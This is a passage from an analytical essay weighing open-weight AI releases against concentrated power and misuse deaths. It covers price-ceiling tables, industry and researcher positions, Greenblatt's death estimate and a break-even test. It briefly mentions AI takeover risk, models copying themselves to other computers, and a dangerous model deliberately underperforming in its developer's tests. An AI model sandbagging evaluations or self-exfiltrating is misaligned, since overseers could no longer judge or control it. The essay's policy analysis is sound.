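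A state could offer a public model without releasing its weights and sell access at cost. This would avoid most of the misuse risk and limit what private providers could charge for similar quality. If the model stayed close to the frontier, it would also give public bodies their own capability to counterbalance a private developer's. Reaching the frontier is the expensive part. A government could start from an existing open-weight model and train it further, but it would then depend on someone else to publish a better one.

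State ownership also gives a government the power to cut off its own citizens, and a leader who wanted obedient AI would have one fewer supplier to persuade. An independent board could run the model, as central banks run monetary policy, but a determined government might remove the board's independence. Several allied countries could share the costs and each keep a working copy, so no member could cut off the others. They would have to agree in advance on who may use the model and for what, and protect each copy from theft.

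### Publishing in stages, or later

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Public testing institutes would set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and developers would have to provide evidence that a model falls below them. Most models could still be published. Those above a threshold would be available only to vetted researchers or in sandboxes, and the most dangerous might never be safe for any level of open access. Licences alone would not be enough, because people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's terms prohibited it.

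The scheme would benefit scientists more than customers. A company looking for a replacement needs to run a model in its business, and the restricted levels would not allow that. Customers could freely use only the models that had passed the tests, though these might be good enough for most office work.

One developer's caution achieves little if others publish anyway. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic applied strict safeguards to Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those scores do not show that R1 was equally dangerous, and nobody had run a common test to find out. Earlier, in 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. That August, two computer science graduates published their own version of the full-sized model, more than two months before OpenAI released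 the original.

Delaying a release can give defenders time. A developer could first run its model against widely used software, report the flaws it finds, and wait until most users have installed the fixes rather than until a fixed date. No developer can be sure it has found every flaw, however, and in biology the wait could last many years.

A delayed release can also be much safer if other developers have already published comparable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, took about five months to match Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. If an American company waited a year before publishing a model of that ability, hackers would already have had an equivalent for about seven months. The release would then add little harm, though the wait would also have prevented little. It would still be useful to government contractors that can't use Chinese models. A rule that allowed companies to publish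 any model no more dangerous than the best open one would therefore have some value at low risk, as long as they tested each kind of danger separately.

### How long a delay leaves the model useful

The price ceiling from the start of the discussion can be used to estimate the cost of waiting. Suppose again that the present provider's service is worth 100 to a customer. An open model costs 12 to use and 5 to switch to, and it loses 2 in value for every month it trails. With a lag of L months, the most that the present provider can charge is

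12 + 2L + 5

The table compares this with a closed rival that is worth 97, charges 20 and also costs 5 to switch to. The last column shows what the customer loses if its provider cuts it off when the price is 20, excluding any damage from the interruption.

| Best alternative | Value to the customer | Price ceiling | Loss if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rival | 97 | 28 | 8 |
| Open model 3 months behind | 94 | 23 | 3 |
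| Open model 6 months behind | 88 | 29 | 9 |
| Open model 12 months behind | 76 | 41 | 21 |
| Open model 24 months behind | 52 | 65 | 45 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 80 |

With these figures, an open model holds the price down more than the closed rival does only if it is less than five and a half months behind. Its value in an emergency lasts much longer, and even a model two years behind almost halves the loss to a customer with no other alternative. A one-year delay would therefore remove most of the open model's effect on prices but keep much of its value in an emergency.

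The monthly loss of 2 is an assumption, and it varies with the work. It might be 0.5 for summarising emails, in which case the open model would restrain prices more than the closed rival does until 22 months had passed. It might be 4 for programmers who benefit from every new release, which shortens the period to less than three months. Faster progress also shortens it. A delay also leaves the leader with more power from having a more capable model.

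### The instruments compared

The ratings below assume that each instrument works roughly as its supporters intend. The first and last rows are the reference cases.

| Instrument | Check on power over terms | Check on power to cut off | Check on power from superior capability | Added misuse risk | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rivals | Strong, unless all impose the same conditions | Good against one company | Some, if rivals are equally skilled | Low, but competition may weaken safeguards | All obey the same government |
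| Common protocols and portability | Modest | Weak without earlier backups | None | Very low, with some privacy risk | No rival is good enough |
| EU orders on Android and clouds | Modest, mainly over the platform owners | Weak | Very little | Low, if certification works | Appeals, delay and gaps in the law |
| Tested second supplier | Strong for large buyers | Strong if the supplier is independent | Very little | Very low | Shared cloud, or too little spare capacity |
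| Escrow and licensed host | Weak unless the price is fixed | Strong against the developer, weak against its government | Very little | Low with few copies | The model ages, or a state bans its use |
| Vetted access | Weak | Weak, since the provider can revoke it | Moderate if outsiders choose the users | Low in a sandbox, higher with downloads | The provider leaves out its critics, or a copy leaks |
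| Public or allied model, weights kept private | Moderate if close to the frontier | Strong against foreign suppliers | Moderate if close to the frontier | Low | High cost, or abuse by the government that owns it |
| Open release after tests and a delay | Fades within months for demanding work | Strong for a year or more | Weak | Moderate, or low if equal models are already open | Others publish first |
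| Full open release at once | Strong | Strongest, for those with hardware | Moderate, limited by computing power | Highest | Nobody can recall the model |

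## Weighing the reduction in concentrated power against the cost of misuse

Publishing a frontier model's weights protects customers more than any other measure, but it also helps attackers the most. Companies had to take a position on this tradeoff in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. Most opposed a ban but disagreed about what to do instead.

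### What each side wants

The July letter, which Microsoft and Nvidia both published, treats concentration as a safety problem in its own right. It argues that if society relies on a few closed models, they become "single points of failure". It also predicts that published weights will increase competition among developers, clouds and chipmakers, and free customers from depending on one provider. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid premature restrictions. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a similar case in a 2023 essay, when models could do far less.

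Open models can be single points of failure too. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many applications, a flaw in one spreads to all the products built on it. This is a real concern because one family of models, Kimi, receives 61 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models.

Amodei also opposed a ban in his reply, which Anthropic published three days after the letter. He argued that the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect AI companies from competition without stopping attacks. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He most fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Publishing weights hardly affects that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government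 trains in secret for its army.

Amodei wants the US to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. He also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

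The measures on chips and distillation would probably make American providers harder to replace, which Amodei does not mention. He says that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier, and most models that customers can download are Chinese. In the earlier price example, increasing an open model's lag from 3 months to 12 raised the price ceiling it set from 23 to 41. The measures may still be worthwhile if they prevent a dictatorship from gaining military superiority.

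Advocates of non-proliferation want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, much as governments try to keep uranium away from them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. They want governments to track advanced AI chips and to agree never to publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They think publishing such a model could be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon.

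Their answer to concentrated power is deterrence between states. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on the strongest AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, and that threat should discourage it from trying. This might protect China from the United States, or the United States from China, but it offers little protection to citizens whose own president uses AI against them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks wherever they come from. They proposed this as the main approach to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that non-proliferation worked moderately well for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard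 to get. The techniques for building AI are widely known, so they expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. They would use that time to help hospitals, schools and power grid operators find their weaknesses, and to improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Kapoor and Narayanan also fear the power that a government would need to enforce non-proliferation. It would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control access to APIs, and each new technology could prompt demands for more controls. A ban on dangerous releases could therefore concentrate power itself, by helping a government that wanted to control what its critics can use. A narrow rule with independent testers and a right of appeal would carry less of this risk than an emergency order.

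Resilience only works if somebody pays for it and carries it out. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little so far, and that its slow procedures make unilateral orders to AI companies look attractive. The few months they describe also help more against hacking than against a pandemic.

### Who would gain

Nearly everyone in this argument would gain from winning it. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, would pay less for them. Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic, on the other side, of using safety to defend its business.

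The researchers also have industry ties. Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which signed the letter. When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their strategy, Wang was running Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers.

Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Amodei rejected a ban that would have removed his cheapest competitors. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, signed the letter after initially not signing. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have been more worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer, so its signature may have been self-interested.

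### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Hardly anyone in the debate says how many deaths they expect from an open release. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He wrote the post after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons.

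Greenblatt estimated that publishing models with that ability would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if nobody published such models and closed ones had strong safeguards. Most of the deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said killed about 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

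A rise of 0.1 per cent gives 0.001 × 30 million, or 30,000 deaths a year. Pandemics of that size alone would cause 100,000 deaths a year only if the rise were 0.33 per cent, which is a lot more than "somewhat". Greenblatt doesn't give a breakdown, but he says the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare and very large disasters account for much of the average. A pandemic could kill far more people than COVID-19 did, and one widely reported attack could inspire others. The table shows one invented combination that would produce his total.

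| Event | Added chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller outbreak | 0.5% | 1 million | 5,000 |
| Pandemic like COVID-19 | 0.15% | 30 million | 45,000 |
| Much worse pandemic | 0.01% | 500 million | 50,000 |

Half of the estimated deaths here come from an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Nobody can measure such a chance, so another reasonable estimate of the total could easily be three times larger or smaller. Greenblatt called his figure quite uncertain, though he understood that experts had reached similar ones.

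In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts thought AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki. That rise of 1.2 percentage points would cause an average of 1,200 deaths a year if each extra epidemic killed 100,000 people, or 360,000 if each killed 30 million. Open weights would account for only part of this, because the survey concerned AI in general. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the increase in risk.

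### Why Greenblatt still leans towards release

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. Menlo Ventures' figures support him, at least for business customers. Businesses were spending about $177 billion a year on AI in September 2026, so even if open weights halved their bills, the saving of about $88 billion would fall short of his lower figure. This estimate leaves out the extra use that cheaper AI would bring, but customers can already get much of the saving from open models that don't help people make weapons.

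He nevertheless judges that release is probably worth the deaths, because he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average across the outcomes he considers possible. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies study and retrain models freely, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt mentions that this awareness also makes an AI-enabled coup less likely, but the wider distribution of power is not one of his main reasons.

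By Greenblatt's figures, even a small benefit would be enough to justify open release. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, which is 16,000 times the 100,000 deaths that he expects from one year of open release. The benefit of each such year would therefore outweigh those deaths if it reduced the larger danger by more than one part in 16,000. But release would be disastrous if it increased that danger by a similar amount. He accepts that open models might also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful, so his conclusion depends on which of two very uncertain effects is larger.

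He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and would not campaign for release, but he thinks people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it either. In his view, a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He also wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might make the risk two or three times smaller. Better checks on DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

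### Objections to his estimate

One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, the world could keep most of the research benefit by publishing only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones and are cheaper to filter. Someone in the same discussion answered that researchers did use 70-billion-parameter models and would probably move to larger ones. The reader's objection is serious because safety research is one of the two main benefits Greenblatt lists. He also says that open weights would have much smaller benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

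Another reader pointed out that terrorists could already cause far more damage than they do, but seldom try. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but said a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce the low probabilities in his estimate. Others thought he was too optimistic. North Korea, for example, might be unable to build a frontier model but quite able to retrain one that someone else had published. A dangerous model might also deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, and nobody could recall it once it was public.

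Greenblatt gave several conditions under which he would probably oppose release:

- The model speeds up AI research considerably, for instance by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.
- It can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there.
- It greatly speeds up research into new biological weapons.
- It would reveal important research advances that other developers do not yet know.

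He would also change his mind if he expected companies and governments to handle future risks well, because the benefit of release would then be too small to justify the deaths. His estimate therefore applies to a fairly narrow range of models, and by late 2026 the best open models were much more capable than the ones he had in mind.

### A break-even test

Greenblatt's argument is mainly about AI takeover, but the same kind of calculation works for concentrated power. If an open release causes extra deaths through misuse and makes a seizure of power less likely, the two effects balance when

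reduction in the yearly chance of a seizure = extra misuse deaths per year ÷ harm of a seizure, counted in deaths

If the release causes 100,000 extra deaths a year and a seizure of power is as bad as one billion deaths, the release has to reduce the probability of a seizure by at least 0.01 percentage points each year to offset those deaths.

Deaths are an awkward measure of the harm from a seizure of power, because dictatorship does most of its harm to people who survive it. Someone who thinks a permanent world dictatorship would be as bad as killing one person in eight should use a figure of one billion deaths. For a dictatorship that lasted 20 years in a single country, a figure closer to 10 million might be appropriate. The table gives the required reduction, in percentage points a year, for several values of both inputs.

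| Extra misuse deaths per year | Seizure as bad as 10 million deaths | As bad as 100 million | As bad as 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Whether a release could achieve these reductions depends on how likely a seizure of power is. Davidson's "very made up" figure for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 per cent. Spread over 20 years, that is about 0.5 per cent a year. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points would then remove a fiftieth of the risk, which sounds achievable. A reduction of 0.1 points would remove a fifth, which is a lot to expect from a model release that doesn't change who controls armies and data centres. A reduction of a full point would be impossible, since the annual risk is only half a point.

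The test can also include hacking, which mostly costs money. At Greenblatt's value of $1 million to $10 million per life, $100 billion of damage a year counts as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths.

### What closed rivals already provide

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Casper and colleagues also accept that keeping some models closed might concentrate a lot of power. But an open release deserves credit only for the protection against concentrated power that it adds to what competing closed providers and older or filtered open models already provide.

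The next table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

| What exists | Yearly chance of a seizure of power | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier developer | 0.600% | |
| Several closed developers | 0.500% | 0.100 points |
| The same, plus open models that are a year old or filtered | 0.490% | 0.010 points |
| The same, plus unfiltered open models near the frontier | 0.485% | 0.005 points |

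Having many developers and open models reduces the danger by 0.115 points in total, more than ten times what the test requires for 100,000 deaths and a harm of one billion. But the last step, releasing open models, causes the deaths and contributes only 0.005 points, half of what the test requires. Someone who compared the open world directly with a monopoly would credit the release with the whole reduction and approve it, even though it fails the test.

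The size of that last step is unknown. It would be larger if near-frontier weights let several followers speed up their own research soon after the leader did, and smaller if the leader kept its best models private or had far more computing power. It could even be negative, because a published model also reaches governments that want to repress their citizens, and a pandemic or wave of cyberattacks that the model made possible would give a leader an excuse to claim emergency powers.

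Filtering improves the trade-off much more clearly. An opposition party that searches laws and contracts doesn't need detailed virology, so removing it keeps almost all of the protection against a seizure of power. If filtering cuts expected deaths from 100,000 to between 33,000 and 50,000, as Greenblatt's guess implies, the required reduction falls to between 0.0033 and 0.005 points. The hypothetical release above would then narrowly meet the requirement. Filtering doesn't improve the trade-off as easily for hacking.

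### How dangerous the model is

The sides agree more about weaker models than their public dispute suggests. Amodei would exempt them from testing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that openness may be worth the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes open weights for its two lower tiers, partly to spread economic value beyond the established companies, but not for the highest tier. Tse and colleagues list spreading power among the benefits of openness, but add that these benefits don't settle whether to publish any particular frontier model.

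The hard cases are models near the point where they become dangerous, because developers often can't tell whether a model has passed it. In 2025 Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that OpenAI's o3 could substantially help amateurs make such weapons, if testers drew out its full abilities. Publishing a model with a 35 per cent chance of causing 100,000 deaths a year would cause 35,000 deaths a year on average, and the required reduction would be 0.0035 points. The later laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit to beginners, which is a reason to lower the 35 per cent estimate, though the trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

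As models improve, the expected deaths from misuse could rise much faster than the political benefit. A model that helped experts design new pathogens might belong in the bottom row of the break-even table. In that row, even if a seizure of power were as bad as a billion deaths, breaking even would require reducing the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points a year. Better tests would therefore change more minds than further argument about openness in general. That is a good reason to support Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, even if one distrusts his motives.

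### Whether others will publish anyway

If a rival will publish a similar model in three months, a release causes only a quarter of a year's deaths, or 25,000, and provides only a quarter of a year's protection against a seizure of power. Both sides of the test shrink by the same proportion, so a release that would fail without the rival still fails.

The rival's plans are a better excuse for a release that has a benefit the rival's model lacks. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority or lose the field to China. An American model no more dangerous than the best Chinese one would add little risk and still be useful to government contractors.

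A government considering a rule for all developers faces a different decision from a single developer. The rule could prevent the full 100,000 deaths a year if every developer complied, but if Chinese developers did not, an American rule might prevent very few of those deaths and leave American customers with fewer alternatives. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

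China's policy is uncertain. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* explains that Chinese companies first published their weights to win users, attention and feedback. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

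On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later. If the final rules stopped such releases, attackers would lose their supply of new open models near the frontier, and customers abroad would lose most of their best replacements. Those customers could still buy access to Chinese models, but a Chinese company or its government could then cut them off, as an American company or its government can now.
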